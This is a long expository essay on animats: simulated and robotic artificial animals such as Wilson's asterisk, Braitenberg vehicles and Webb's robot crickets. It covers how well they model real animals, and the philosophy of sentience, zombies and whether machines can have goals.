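# Animats and artificial animals: robots as models of animal minds, and the evidence for sentience

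## What an animat is, and three questions to ask about it

An animat is an artificial animal, either a robot or a creature in a computer simulation, that senses its surroundings and acts in them. Researchers build animats to test ideas about how real animals produce their behaviour, and to develop artificial intelligence by starting with very simple creatures and working up. Animats also interest philosophers because, if a machine with a few parts can do what an insect does, this raises the question of whether the machine has a mind, and whether the insect does.

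The word "animat" comes from Stewart Wilson, a researcher at the Rowland Institute for Science in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Knowledge Growth in an Artificial Animal* (Wilson, 1985) describes four features of simple animals. An animal receives many sensory signals, most of which don't matter at any given moment. It can act, and its actions tend to change the signals. Certain signals have special status, such as those that come with eating, or the absence of pain. The animal acts to get these special signals at close to the best possible rate. Wilson used "animat" as a short name for a model with these four features.

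The list doesn't restrict what the model is made of, so the word has come to cover several kinds of system. Wilson's animat was a simulation, and others are robots. *Learning and Decision-making in Artificial Animals* (Strannegård, Svangård and colleagues, 2018) adopts Wilson's four features and allows for both, since its animats can model frogs and bees or control a physical machine. There is also a hybrid kind, in which living neurons in a dish control a robot or a simulated body. *Of (zombie) mice and animats*, by Nasuto and Bishop, uses the word only for this kind, describing animats as "robotic embodiments of neural cultures grown in vitro". Wilson's sense is older and wider, so "hybrid animat" is a clearer name for what Nasuto and Bishop describe.

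By 1990 there was enough of this work to fill a conference in Paris. In the proceedings, *From Animals to Animats*, Meyer and Wilson describe the meeting as a test of the hypothesis that people who study animal behaviour and people who build autonomous robots would have important interests in common, and they judged that the hypothesis passed. The topics on the contents page range from prey-catching in toads to "curiosity and boredom" in artificial neural networks, which suggests how freely researchers already used psychological words for both animals and machines.

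### Wilson's asterisk

The first thing called an animat was an asterisk on a computer screen. It moved around a grid of 18 rows and 58 columns, and stepping off one side brought it back on the opposite side. The letter F stood for food and T for a tree. At each step the program read the eight squares around the asterisk and coded each in two bits: 11 for food, 01 for a tree, 00 for open ground. Those sixteen bits were the animat's only information about its surroundings, so it could not detect food two squares away.

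A store of 400 rules linked the readings to moves. A typical rule amounted to "food to the east and none elsewhere, so step east", and a rule could contain "don't care" signs that let it cover many situations. Each rule had a numerical strength, and stronger rules were more likely to decide the next move.

Food rewards only the last step of a path, though the earlier steps were just as necessary. Wilson addressed this with a method adapted from the computer scientist John Holland. The rules behind each move passed a fifth of their strength to the rules behind the previous move, and the rules that led directly to food received the reward, so earlier moves gradually gained strength too. The updated strength is S′ = S − eS + p, where S is the total strength of the rules in use, e is the fraction they pass back (0.2) and p is the amount they receive. If p holds steady, S settles at p/e, so a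 set of rules that regularly receives 100 units ends up with a strength of 500. The program also created new rules by combining parts of strong existing ones, and generated a new rule whenever no existing one fitted.

In the environment Wilson used most, which presented 92 distinct local scenes, an asterisk moving at random needed about 41 steps to reach food. The best possible average was 2.2. After 8,000 trials, the animat needed between 4 and 5. It did almost as well when Wilson switched off the breeding of rules, but each rule then applied to only a few scenes. Trial and error therefore accounted for most of the improvement in finding food, and breeding made the rules more general.

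This is a real result about learning, but not about any particular species, and Wilson didn't claim otherwise. He hoped that simple cases would give insight into intelligence in general. He puts "knowing" in quotation marks when he writes that the animat gives the impression of knowing the woods, and he slips from calling it "it" to calling it "he".

### Tortoises and vehicles

The British neurophysiologist William Grey Walter was a forerunner of Wilson. From 1949 onwards he built a series of small wheeled robots, his "tortoises". *Grey Walter's Anticipatory Tortoises* describes them as machines for understanding the behaviour of living organisms, and traces one part of the design to a wartime conversation in which the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested to Walter that the brain's electrical rhythms might reflect a scanning process in the cortex. Walter implemented this idea as a rotating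 photoelectric cell that scanned the room. When the cell detected a light, it stopped scanning and the tortoise headed for the light. Wilson called this machine "a sort of sub-animat" because it chose its actions according to its needs and what it sensed, but its rules never changed. Walter built a second machine that could learn a conditioned response.

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined even simpler machines. His book *Vehicles* (1984) describes fourteen types, starting with one that has a single sensor and a single motor and becoming more complicated. *Planet Braitenberg* (Smart, 2020) treats them as thought experiments, though they could be built. Shalizi points out in a review of *Vehicles* that engineers had built some very similar devices in the 1940s and 1950s.

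One of these machines has two light sensors at the front, left and right, and two wheels at the back, each with its own motor. A lamp ahead and to the left gives a reading of 0.8 on the left sensor and 0.4 on the right. Each wheel runs at ten centimetres per second multiplied by the reading of the sensor that feeds it, and the wheels are ten centimetres apart.

Suppose first that the wires cross. The left sensor feeds the right wheel, which runs at 8 centimetres per second, and the right sensor feeds the left wheel, which runs at 4. Because the right wheel is faster, the vehicle turns left, towards the lamp, at (8 − 4)/10 = 0.4 radians per second, or about 23 degrees per second. As it comes to face the lamp, the two readings even out and it stops turning. If it overshoots, the lamp is on its right, so the left wheel speeds up and turns it back. The light gets brighter as the vehicle approaches,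 so both wheels speed up and it hits the lamp at speed.

Now uncross the wires and change nothing else. The left wheel runs at 8 and the right wheel at 4, and the vehicle turns right, away from the lamp, at the same 23 degrees per second. The readings fall as it leaves, so it slows down and lingers in the dark. (With the lamp dead ahead the readings are equal and it may run straight into it, as lecture notes from the University of Sussex observe. But here any small error in its aim grows instead of shrinking.)

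Braitenberg labels the two vehicles "aggression" and "fear", and people who watch them find the labels natural. He predicts that we will want to use psychological language about such machines, although "there is nothing in these vehicles that we have not put there ourselves" (reprinted in Swarthmore College's *Cogs1 Spring 2007*, 2007).

He drew a lesson about method from this and named it the "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention". *Braitenberg Vehicles*, a page by a programmer who simulated the machines, explains that it is much harder to guess an internal structure from behaviour than to build one that produces it. Suppose a third vehicle has straight wires that slow the wheels down, so that each wheel runs at ten centimetres per second times one minus the reading on its own side. The left wheel runs at 2 and the right wheel at 6, so the vehicle turns left, towards the lamp, at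 (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4 radians per second, exactly the rate of the "aggressive" one. Somebody who timed only the turn could not tell the two apart. They would have to think of the right test, such as switching off the lamp, which makes the aggressive vehicle stop and the third run at full speed. The problem is harder with an insect, which has far more connections than the two wires in each of these vehicles.

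### Three questions

Three questions about an animat are easy to confuse: whether it explains how some animal behaves, whether it has goals or any understanding of what it is doing, and whether it feels anything.

Suppose a biologist studying a beetle that steers towards light suspects that its nerves cross over like the wires of the aggressive vehicle. Covering the vehicle's left sensor stops its right wheel while the left wheel keeps going, so the vehicle circles to the right. The beetle should do the same with its left eye covered. If it does, and recordings from its nerves show the crossed connection, the biologist has a decent explanation of how the beetle steers. For this one piece of behaviour, the answer to the first question is yes.

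That answer doesn't tell us whether the vehicle wants to reach the lamp. The explanation contains two readings, two wires and two wheel speeds, and it doesn't need the word "aggressive". One could still argue that the vehicle has a goal in some thin sense, since it ends up at the lamp from many different starting points, but that depends on what a goal is, which studying the beetle can't settle. The explanation also doesn't tell us whether the beetle feels anything as it turns, because the prediction about circling is the same either way.

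The fact that wiring explains an animat's steering also doesn't show that the animat feels nothing. Humans feel, even though there is plenty of evidence that their movements have physical explanations too, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* notes.

Of the three questions, writers most often merge the second and third. Nasuto and Bishop, for example, describe an optimistic view of hybrid animats, which they go on to criticise. On this view, the machines first achieve "intentional behaviour" and then acquire the status of sentient beings "along the way". Intentional behaviour may bring sentience with it, but that claim needs an argument.

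The questions are separate, but an answer to one may still be evidence about another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* gives the example of fever, which is evidence of influenza even though either can occur without the other. Similarly, a capacity for flexible, goal-directed action might turn out to be evidence of feeling, but we can count it as evidence only if we have some reason to think the two go together.

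### The terms

A creature's state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like, for the creature itself, to be in that state. The phrase "something it is like" is the philosopher Thomas Nagel's. He assumed that there is something it is like to be a bat, but doubted that we could ever know or describe it. Phenomenal consciousness is a narrower notion than being awake, or being able to notice and respond to things. It also differs from what the philosopher Ned Block called access consciousness, where information is available to a creature for reasoning and controlling what it does.

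Sentience is the capacity for conscious experiences that feel good or bad. A dog that hurts when it steps on a thorn is sentient. A creature that saw colours but never found anything pleasant or unpleasant would have phenomenal consciousness without sentience in this sense. Some writers use "sentience" for phenomenal consciousness in general, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

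Nociception is the detection of damaging stimuli and the response to them, and it can happen without felt pain. When you touch a hot stove, a reflex through the spinal cord pulls your hand away before you feel pain. An animat can have something like nociception. Strannegård and colleagues give their animats needs, each with a level between 0 and 1. One possible need is bodily integrity, and they name nociceptors as its biological counterpart. The reward for a need is the change in its level, so a drop from 0.8 to 0.7 counts as −0.1. They call the signal that results from a frustrated need a "pain signal". This definition is unobjectionable within a learning program, but it doesn't settle whether the animat feels pain.

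Intentionality is the property of being about something, and has little to do with intending. A belief that it is raining is about the weather, and it is false if the sky is clear. For the light-seeking vehicle, the question is whether the voltage in its left wire is about the lamp in anything like this way, or merely rises when the lamp is near. Nasuto and Bishop use the term alongside "genuine understanding", and intentionality is the main property they deny to present-day robots.

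A philosophical zombie is an imagined being that is physically identical to a conscious being but has no conscious experience. Your zombie twin breathes in over a pan of roasting coffee and says that it loves the smell, just as you would, but it has no experience of the smell. Philosophers use the idea to argue against physicalism, the view that the mind is wholly physical, and David Chalmers has done so most systematically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the simplest version of the argument: zombies are conceivable; whatever is conceivable is possible; therefore zombies are possible. If they are possible, it seems that the physical facts alone do not determine the facts about experience.

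The argument depends heavily on what "conceivable" means. If it means only that you can grasp the idea of pain without grasping the idea of a particular brain process, the first premise is easy to accept. But by that standard it is also conceivable that pi is a ratio of two whole numbers, which is impossible, so the second premise fails. If it means that no amount of pure reasoning could rule zombies out, the second premise looks more plausible, but the first needs a defence. Daniel Dennett thinks that people who claim to conceive of zombies haven't imagined them thoroughly enough. Daniel Stoljar objects that we probably don't know all the relevant physical facts, and so can't properly conceive of the duplicate. Many physicalists grant that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible, because they think experiences are identical with physical states, even if only science could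 discover this.

Braitenberg's vehicles are not zombies, because they don't duplicate anything conscious. Nasuto and Bishop's "zombie mouse", a living mouse whose behaviour comes from externally imposed patterns of brain activity, isn't strictly a zombie either. Hardly anyone believes that zombies actually exist. The zombie argument is about what is possible in the broadest sense, so a person could accept all of it and have no new reason to doubt that a particular dog or crab is in pain.

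## When a robot is a good model of an animal

Researchers build robots to find out how real animals steer, walk and find their way home. Barbara Webb built a series of robot crickets and then examined what such robots can show. *Can robots make good models of biological behaviour?* (Webb, 2001) sets two conditions for a biorobotic model. It must be a physical machine that senses and acts in the real world, and its builder must be trying to answer a question about a living thing. Wilson's asterisk fails the first condition because its woods existed only inside a computer. An industrial robot arm fails the second because its makers don't care whether it works like a living arm.

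In this kind of research, scientists build a robot to find out what a hypothesis predicts. A biologist suspects that certain parts, connected in a certain way, produce a behaviour. Because the parts affect each other and the animal's surroundings, it's often too hard to work out on paper what they would do, so researchers build them and watch. If the robot doesn't behave like the animal, either the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete, or the robot doesn't implement it accurately.

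### Finding a singing male

A male cricket sings by rubbing his wings together, and a female who is ready to mate walks towards the sound. She has to tell her own species' song from other sounds and find where it is coming from. The song has a characteristic pitch and rhythm of short pulses, called syllables. By the 1980s, there seemed to be evidence for the natural assumption that her brain first recognises the song and then locates it. The firing rate of a neuron in the cricket's brain varied with how well females responded to different versions of the song, so the neuron appeared to be the recogniser.

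In 1988, Weber and Thorson remarked that a two-eared robot with a simple steering rule could be made to track a song much as a female cricket does. Webb quotes this in *What does robotics offer animal behaviour?* (2000) as the kind of claim people make without appreciating what it involves. The builder has to choose the robot's speed, find microphones that work like a cricket's ears, settle every detail of the wiring, and decide how similar the behaviour must be to count as a success. Webb knew this from experience, since she had already described a robot model of the cricket in *Modeling Biological Behaviour or "Dumb Animals and Stupid Robots"* (1993).

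A cricket locates sound largely through the structure of its ears. They are on its front legs and joined by an air-filled tube, so sound reaches each eardrum from outside and from inside, after entering on the other side of the body. Each eardrum moves in response to the difference in pressure between its two faces.

To see why this helps, suppose that sound takes 50 microseconds (millionths of a second) to travel around the body from one ear to the other, and 50 microseconds to travel through the tube. The male is on the left, and his song has a frequency of 5,000 hertz, so each wave lasts 200 microseconds. At the left eardrum, the sound from inside has gone around to the right ear and back through the tube, so it is 100 microseconds, or half a wave, behind the sound from outside. The pressure outside peaks when the pressure inside is lowest, and the eardrum moves as much as it can. At the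 right eardrum, the outside sound has spent 50 microseconds going around the body, and the inside sound has spent the same time in the tube. They arrive together and push equally on both faces, so the eardrum stays still.

In this simplified cricket, the movement of an eardrum is proportional to |sin(πfd)|, where f is the frequency and d is the delay between the two sounds. At 10,000 hertz the delay at the left eardrum is a whole wave, so the left eardrum stays still too, and the female can't tell which way to turn. At 1,000 hertz the left eardrum moves only 31% as much as it does at 5,000. Real ears are more complicated, but they also give good directional information only around the pitch of the species' own song. Webb reports that a robot with a copy of this arrangement responded only to songs at the right pitch, without needing a separate part to check the pitch.

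Webb hypothesized that recognizing the song's rhythm also needs no separate mechanism, because of the timing of the first neurons that the ears feed. Her later robot used a circuit of four neurons. In a simplified circuit of the same size, each side has an auditory neuron and a motor neuron. The auditory neuron adds up the signal from its ear and fires when the total reaches 10. If the left ear sends 2 units per millisecond and the right ear sends 1, the left neuron fires after 5 milliseconds and the right after 10. Whichever fires first sets off the motor neuron on its own side and briefly blocks the other one, so the robot turns left, towards the song.

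The robot can compare which neuron fires first only at the start of a syllable, because after that both are firing. A silent gap lets the totals drain away, so the next syllable allows a new comparison. Suppose draining takes 15 milliseconds. A song with 20-millisecond syllables and 20-millisecond gaps then allows 25 comparisons a second, and the robot keeps correcting its course. If the gaps shrink to 5 milliseconds, the totals never drain away, and the robot gets only one useful turn, at the beginning. If the gaps stretch to half a second, it gets about two corrections a second and wanders in between. So although no part of the robot measures rhythm, it will tend to reach a loudspeaker that plays the right rhythm and miss one that plays the wrong rhythm.

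On this view, the female locates whatever sounds her ears and neurons can locate, without first recognising the song. The songs she seems not to recognise are the ones that don't drive her steering properly.

Webb and her colleagues tested the idea on three robots, each closer to the cricket than the last. The first was crude, and bigger and slower than a cricket, but it showed that a single mechanism could produce both the approach to the song and the preference for a particular song pattern. The second processed sound at a cricket's speed, so the researchers could play it real cricket song. The third had simulated neurons that fired in spikes, like real ones, so the researchers could examine the neurons' activity as well as the robot's path. This robot "chose" between sound sources with different rhythms. Webb says it reproduced experiments that biologists had taken to demonstrate a recognition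 mechanism in the cricket, though the robot had no such mechanism. She suggests that the supposed recogniser neuron may play no direct part in the behaviour.

The robots also differed from crickets in many ways. They rolled on wheels, and Webb made almost no attempt to copy how a cricket moves its legs. More seriously, the circuit was partly a guess. Biologists had identified many of the neurons in the cricket's auditory system, but trying to build the robot showed that nobody was clear about how they connected to control walking. The robot made it reasonable to doubt that the cricket has a separate recogniser, but testing this would require experiments on crickets, such as silencing the neuron and seeing whether the female still ignores the wrong songs.

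### Seven ways to compare a model with an animal

Researchers often judge a model by whether it is "realistic", a word Webb thinks they use for several different things. They may mean that the model contains a lot of detail, has the right mechanism, or helps us understand the animal. She separates seven dimensions on which models differ.

A robot model is relevant if it represents an identifiable living system and produces hypotheses that biologists can test on that system. The cricket robot does well by this standard because it models a known animal and casts doubt on the role of a particular neuron. A robot that uses a technique from bees to fly down corridors may be excellent engineering, but it is less relevant if its builder isn't trying to learn about bees.

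Level is the size of the model's basic units, which can be anything from molecules to whole societies. In the third cricket robot, the units are neurons. In some robots that sort objects as ants do, they are simple rules of behaviour, such as what to do when the robot bumps into something. A lower level doesn't necessarily make a model more biological, although people tend to assume it does. Webb points out that most robots controlled by "neural networks" have little to do with real brains.

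Generality is the number of animals a model applies to. The cricket robot isn't very general, because few animals have ears like a cricket's. Webb doesn't mind, as she thinks general principles tend to come out of the close study of particular cases. Her review gives some support for this with a robot that models bats hunting moths. The robot homed in on fluttering targets because its method of locating things worked only on the echoes that fluttering wings produce. Biologists had assumed that a bat recognises a moth before locating it, but the robot didn't need that first step. The same idea was useful for modelling both bats and crickets, even though they are very distant relatives.

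Abstraction is how much of the animal's complexity the builder leaves out. The cricket robot is detailed in some parts and abstract in others, with carefully copied ears but two wheels in place of legs. A physical model can be more abstract than a simulated one. For example, a robot on two wheels is a simpler model of walking than a computer simulation with six legs.

Structural accuracy is whether the mechanism inside the model is the one inside the animal. This is not the same as detail, because a model can contain a great many details that are wrong. The cricket robot's ears are fairly accurate, its neural circuit is a hypothesis, and its wheels aren't accurate at all. (Some researchers now try to secure accuracy from the start by building models from a connectome, a map of an animal's neurons and their connections.)

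Match is how closely the model's behaviour resembles the animal's, and how well we know this depends on how carefully anyone has checked. One group reported only that their robot's overall behaviour "looked quite similar to that of a real moth". Giving the robot and the animal the same stimuli and measuring both in the same way is a much better test. Researchers could do this with songs for the second cricket robot, but they could not compare its gait with a cricket's.

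Medium is what the model is made of. The cricket robot's medium is mixed, because it responds to real sound travelling through air but its neurons are simulated in a program. A Japanese group went further and wired the antennae of real silkworm moths to a robot moth, because the antennae were about 10,000 times more sensitive than any gas sensor the group could get.

A model's position on these dimensions determines what you can use it for. They are not a test that a model passes or fails, and Webb objected when some of her commentators read them that way. The cricket robot is a good model for studying whether hearing and steering need a separate recogniser, but it would be a terrible one for studying how a cricket coordinates six legs.

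### Why not simulate it?

A simulation is cheaper than a robot and needs no battery, but a programmer has to put the world into it, and tends to put in the parts that seem important. Fred Delcomyn, a biologist who studies walking insects, observed in a commentary on Webb's article that simulations of insect walking generally use the sensory signals researchers believe the legs will produce. In a robot with legs, the signals depend on how the legs actually move and how much weight is on them.

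The difference between simplified and real conditions can matter a lot. The group with the silkworm antennae tried several control systems for following a plume of scent. One was a network evolved in a computer by a program that made random changes to a population of networks and kept the ones that did best. It worked in the simulation but failed in real air, as Webb describes. Locusts have a neuron that responds to approaching objects, and recordings with simple images had suggested that it fires faster and faster until the moment of collision. When researchers put a model of the neuron into a robot and drove it at things, the model didn't always do this, because real scenes are more varied than the laboratory images. They proposed new experiments on locusts as a result.

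Thomas Sugar and Michael McBeath's ball-catching robot is perhaps an even better example, because they went on to compare it with biological fielders. According to one theory, a fielder runs in whatever way keeps the ball's image rising in a straight line. The fielder can do this by holding their eyes still and watching the image cross the retina, or by turning their eyes to follow the ball and keeping that movement steady. The two methods are equivalent for an ideal observer, so earlier theories hadn't distinguished between them. To build the robot, Sugar and McBeath had to choose, and the version that followed the ball with its camera coped better with noise. They then looked at biological fielders, who appeared to follow the ball too. They describe this work in their commentary on Webb's article.

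Simulations can still be useful. Neumann and colleagues, another group of commentators, argued that robots have no fundamental advantage over simulations, which can be more accurate and easier to study. They may be right about vision, since computers can produce very convincing scenes. Webb replied that turbulent plumes of scent and sound bouncing off different surfaces are still extremely hard to simulate. But she accepted that a real environment doesn't guarantee a realistic test, because a robot's wheels slip and its microphones add noise in ways that an animal's legs and ears don't.

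### Invented animals

Researchers can check the cricket robot against a real cricket, but many animats don't correspond to any real animal. In 1978 Daniel Dennett proposed that researchers in artificial intelligence should model a whole simple creature, even an imaginary one, instead of a single part of human ability such as playing chess. His example was an iguana, which is why iguanas recur in the titles of later papers.

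Randall Beer took a similar approach. He designed a simple simulated agent with no direct counterpart in nature and used artificial evolution to give it several vision-guided behaviours. Fitzpatrick explains in *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana* that Beer suggested a careful analysis of how the agent worked could provide evidence about the role internal representations play in thinking.

Webb (2009), in *Animals Versus Animats*, asked how anyone could learn about real biology by simulating animals that don't exist. She argued that animat research can be relevant to biology, but only if we treat it as ordinary model-building. An animat is then a hypothesis about animals, whether or not its maker says so, and somebody should compare it with real ones. If the maker insists that the creature is invented, no observation of a real animal can count against the model, so we can't learn anything about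 real animals from it.

*Some virtues of modeling with both hands*, one of the replies *Adaptive Behavior* published with her paper, supports her and adds an argument. Two different mechanisms may produce the same behaviour, so somebody who judges a model only by its behaviour may describe a mechanism that no real animal has. Evidence about what is inside the animal is the modeller's "good hand", and it makes little sense to work without it.

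Most of the others thought she was right about model-building but too strict about what the models should target. Noble and de Pinedo, in *Iguana modelling is not the only game in town*, agree that people who build animats are making models, even if writing a program doesn't look like ordinary science. *Let Animats Live!* (2009) accepts that animats need validation, but proposes different criteria for it and denies that immunity from criticism is animats' only attraction. In *Don't throw the baby iguana out with the bathwater* (2009), Seth argues that a model can be biologically relevant in many ways, even if it is deliberately unlike any particular animal.

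*Never Mind the Iguana, What About the Tortoise?* (Husbands, 2009) describes how Grey Walter based his model of learning on a close study of Pavlov's experiments with conditioned reflexes, but wasn't modelling a particular species. Walter said that any more detailed comparison between his machines and living creatures "would be purely conjectural". His machines attracted a great deal of attention, but their influence doesn't necessarily mean that they explained anything about an animal.

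The earlier exchange over Webb's 2001 article contains a better argument for unrealistic models. Luc Steels, who uses robots to study the origins of language, pointed out that false assumptions can be useful because they isolate one factor. He mentioned a mathematical model of the evolution of language which assumes that children inherit grammar genetically. The assumption is obviously false, but the model may still explain why building messages out of reusable parts is an advantage. Steels also thought that an artificial system can be worth comparing with a natural one without being a copy of it, as an aeroplane can with a bird. Webb agreed that such comparisons can suggest hypotheses, but she didn't want to call them modelling, since biologists compare two real species without calling one a model of the other.

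Asking what a particular animat is supposed to show resolves much of this dispute. If the claim is that no creature could tell two kinds of object apart without an internal representation of them, an invented agent that did it without one would refute the claim, even if the agent resembled no known animal. But testing a claim about how bees tell flowers apart requires evidence from bees. Beer's agent suits questions about what is necessary for any creature, but Webb is right that we can't learn from it how an actual animal works until somebody compares the two.

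### The charge that there is no method

Some critics think that copying real animals is no better than inventing creatures. In *Methodological Flaws in Cognitive Animat Research*, the control engineers Sanz, Hernandez and colleagues conclude that "building whole iguanas does not contribute to science", although they want machines as adaptable as animals. They use "animat" for robots that mimic animals, so their criticism covers robots like Webb's as well as invented creatures.

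Their main argument is that a good theory predicts more than the data it was built to fit. An animat that matches an animal in one maze or on one glass wall will usually behave quite differently from the animal anywhere else, so its builder has to add or adjust parts for each new setting. A theory that needs this much adjustment doesn't capture any general principle.

Sanz and colleagues also complain that builders copy far more than they need. Stickybot is a robot gecko that climbs glass with adhesive feet, and *Time* magazine listed it among the best inventions of 2006, under toys. Sanz and colleagues prefer the work of Ron Fearing's group, who made adhesives modelled on the tiny hairs of a gecko's toes and measured how well they stuck. They say that modelling the toes is enough to learn how a gecko sticks to a wall. Copying the whole body can even make a result harder to explain. A camera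 that follows a blue dot in a dark room may look trivial, but it is easy to understand. Adding legs, hunger and predators would make it more lifelike, but if it worked, it would be hard to tell which part was responsible.

The gecko example is convincing for geckos' feet, but it doesn't extend to every kind of behaviour. The cricket hypothesis is about a closed loop, in which the robot's turning changes what its ears pick up, which changes how it turns next. The artificial ears are worth measuring on a bench, but that won't show whether they can guide a robot to a loudspeaker.

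Sanz and colleagues also object that the animat isn't a true model because builders' technical shortcuts destroy the "isomorphism", the exact correspondence of parts, between robot and animal. This standard is too high because, as Webb had noted years earlier, hardly any model in biology would meet it. Watson and Crick's model of DNA was one of the most useful in the history of biology, yet it was made of bits of metal whose shapes only roughly represented the molecules, and Watson admitted that the fit was easy to fudge.

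The complaint about weak testing is harder to dismiss, and Webb makes it herself. In her 2000 review, she says that most studies had confirmed hypotheses, and that it was hard to find any in which researchers had tested competing hypotheses and shown one to fail. She suspects a builder with enough design freedom can get almost any complete and coherent theory to work, but she thinks the lack of rigorous evaluation is the larger problem. A few trials in which the robot behaves roughly like the animal can't establish much.

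Webb's best example of a good robot model is a robot lobster. Lobsters find food by following a plume of chemicals through turbulent water. One hypothesis was that they compare the concentration at their two antennules, the small feelers on the head, and turn towards the stronger side. Frank Grasso and colleagues built a robot of the same size and speed as a lobster, with its sensors the same distance apart. They tested it in the tank they used for real lobsters and analysed its tracks by the same methods. Some versions of the rule got the robot to the source, but its tracks differed significantly from a lobster's, a failure they might have missed if they had counted only arrivals. Webb concludes that lobsters must use more information than the concentrations at each instant.

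The criticism applies to much of the work Webb reviewed, but not to robot models in general. The lobster study had a clear hypothesis and a fair comparison, and it produced a negative result that biologists could use.

### Sufficient is not the same as actual

Defenders of animats often call a working robot an existence proof. If a machine with only parts A, B and C performs a certain behaviour, that proves those parts are sufficient for the behaviour under those conditions. A physical robot is stronger proof than a simulation because nobody can object that the programmer made the world too easy.

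But this proof is only about the mechanism. The cricket may have A, B and C, or something else that gives the same result. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, and it affects every kind of model. The third light-seeking vehicle was a small example, because it turned towards the lamp at exactly the same rate as the "aggressive" one.

A match between robot and animal can still be evidence that they share a mechanism, and the more surprising the match, the stronger the evidence. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that crickets use the robot's mechanism, and you then find that they respond to a new song as the robot did. Suppose also that this result had a 90% chance of happening if they use that mechanism and a 60% chance if they don't, because most other mechanisms would lead to the same behaviour. Bayes' theorem then raises your 30% to only 39%. If the shared response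 had been an odd one, with only a 10% chance under other mechanisms, your estimate would rise to 79%, though you would still want to examine the mechanism in the cricket itself. It is therefore better to test a robot on behaviour that its builder didn't design it to produce, especially the animal's peculiar mistakes.

A robot's failure to do what the animal does also needs careful interpretation. The hypothesis being tested may be wrong, or the robot may just have inadequate hardware, such as bad microphones. Grasso's team could draw a conclusion from their robot lobster's failure because they had matched its size, speed and sensors to the animal's.

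Existence proofs are most useful against claims that an animal must have some sophisticated ability. Rats can learn which way to go in a rectangular box, and some researchers explained this by saying that the rat has a cognitive map, an internal representation of a place's layout. Stefano Nolfi and Henrik Lund used artificial evolution to produce a robot that managed the same task without a map, so success in the box doesn't prove that an animal has one. In her commentary on Webb's article, the parrot researcher Irene Pepperberg warned against concluding that the rat has no map. Webb accepted this, but added that biologists should find better behavioural evidence for the map before building elaborate theories on it or looking for it in the brain.

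The same reasoning applies to "theory of mind", the understanding that others see and know things. Chimpanzees follow another's gaze, and some psychologists take this as a sign that they have a theory of mind. One commentator, Krause, imagined a robot that did the same and doubted that it would help to settle the matter. Webb thought that it would help a great deal. If we knew that the robot had nothing like a theory of mind, it would be a mistake to credit the chimpanzee with one purely because it follows gazes. If every attempt to build such a robot failed until somebody gave it a theory of mind, the chimpanzee's behaviour would look like better evidence. Webb's first point is solid, but her second is weaker, since engineers may fail because they haven't thought of the right design. Krause is also partly right, because we could learn from the robot how good our evidence was without learning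 what the chimpanzee understands.

All of these arguments are about mechanisms and abilities. When two commentators objected that robots can't have emotional feelings, Webb replied that this needn't make them failures as models. She is right, because the cricket robot tested how crickets steer. As with the beetle, that leaves open whether crickets feel anything. Some people use robots to discount apparent signs of pain in animals, but they need a further premise about how pain and behaviour are connected, which the cricket robot doesn't provide.

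## Whether an artificial animal can have goals of its own

Braitenberg's vehicle with crossed wires arguably has a goal in a minimal sense, because it reaches a lamp from many different starting points. But a marble in a bowl also ends up at the bottom wherever it starts, and nobody thinks the marble is trying to get there. For the vehicle to have a goal of its own, missing the lamp must be a failure for the vehicle itself, not only for the person who built it.

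Philosophers disagree about what could give an artificial animal goals of its own. Radu Bogdan thinks goals come from the way organisms maintain and reproduce themselves. Michael Wheeler is more interested in how a machine can act sensibly without a detailed inner picture of the world. Supporters of the enactive approach, which treats the mind as part of how living things keep themselves alive, think that only a system that maintains itself has anything to gain or lose.

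### From staying alive to thinking

Bogdan (1994), in *Grounds for Cognition*, asks why organisms process information. He answers that they do it to learn things about their surroundings that bear on how they should behave. They need to learn these things to guide themselves to their goals, since an organism has to find and recognise a goal before it can satisfy it. They have goals because their genes program them to maintain and replicate themselves by engaging with the world. On this account, self-maintenance and replication explain why there are goals, goals explain why there is guidance, and guidance explains why there are minds.

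Bogdan thinks we should work out what job minds do before looking at their machinery. He takes this approach from evolutionary biology. A skunk smells bad because it secretes certain chemicals, but that doesn't explain why it has the equipment to secrete them. It has that equipment because the smell is a good defence, and a different chemical would have done just as well.

Bogdan doesn't think the mind's job is simply to represent the world. The philosopher Frank Ramsey compared a belief to a map by which we steer. Bogdan accepts that maps help people steer, but points out that a map doesn't determine where its user goes. Two hikers with the same map can walk in opposite directions. By the same reasoning, an engineer could install a perfect map of a room in a light-seeking vehicle without giving the vehicle a goal.

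In the simplest form of guidance, the goal is close by and the behaviour is a reflex, so the organism relies almost entirely on the laws of nature and a favourable environment. More sophisticated creatures can pick out particular goals from distant signs. Humans can also model situations that don't exist yet, and create new goals through their desires and plans. The vehicle's steering resembles the simplest form. It works because light gets brighter closer to the lamp. The vehicle cannot check whether the light comes from a lamp or a mirror.

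But guidance is only the third step, and a robot has to start at the first. Bogdan thinks a designed robot could. He doesn't believe goals require biochemistry, and he allows that a robot or computer system has them if it runs programs that link means to ends and "maintain and replicate an internal structure in some environment". The vehicle doesn't repair its wires or build other vehicles, and driving to the lamp doesn't help it do either. It hits the lamp at speed, which may well cause damage. So on Bogdan's account, the vehicle has no goals, although it can steer.

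This condition has some odd results. A computer virus that copies itself between machines and alters its code to escape detection comes closer to meeting it than Webb's robot cricet does. A mule can't reproduce, yet it obviously tries to reach hay. Bogdan could reply that the mule's goals come from a genetic program that its parents did replicate. But it's unclear why replication should matter so much. If a robot found its own materials and repaired itself for a thousand years, it would be strange to say that it had no goals because it never built a second robot.

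### Acting without a picture of the world

A robot with a goal still has to work out how to achieve it, which is harder than it sounds. *God's Machines* (Wheeler, 2008) retells Daniel Dennett's story of a robot that has to fetch its power source from a room that also contains a bomb. The power source is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is on the wagon too, and it blows up the robot. The designers then build a robot that checks every side effect of a plan before acting. This robot never moves because there are too many side effects to check, most of them irrelevant, such as the change in the number of objects in the room when the wagon is pulled out.

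A robot needs to consider only what is relevant. It could have rules for picking out the relevant facts, but then it would need further rules for picking out the relevant rules, and so on. Philosophers call this the frame problem.

Some roboticists avoid the problem of deciding what is relevant by building machines that check their surroundings often instead of reasoning from a detailed inner model, and that rely on special-purpose mechanisms. Wheeler's favourite example is Webb's robot cricket. Its circuit works properly only for the right song, so it never has to judge other sounds irrelevant. The light-seeking vehicle is simpler still. It doesn't have to ignore the number of chairs in the room, because it can't register that number.

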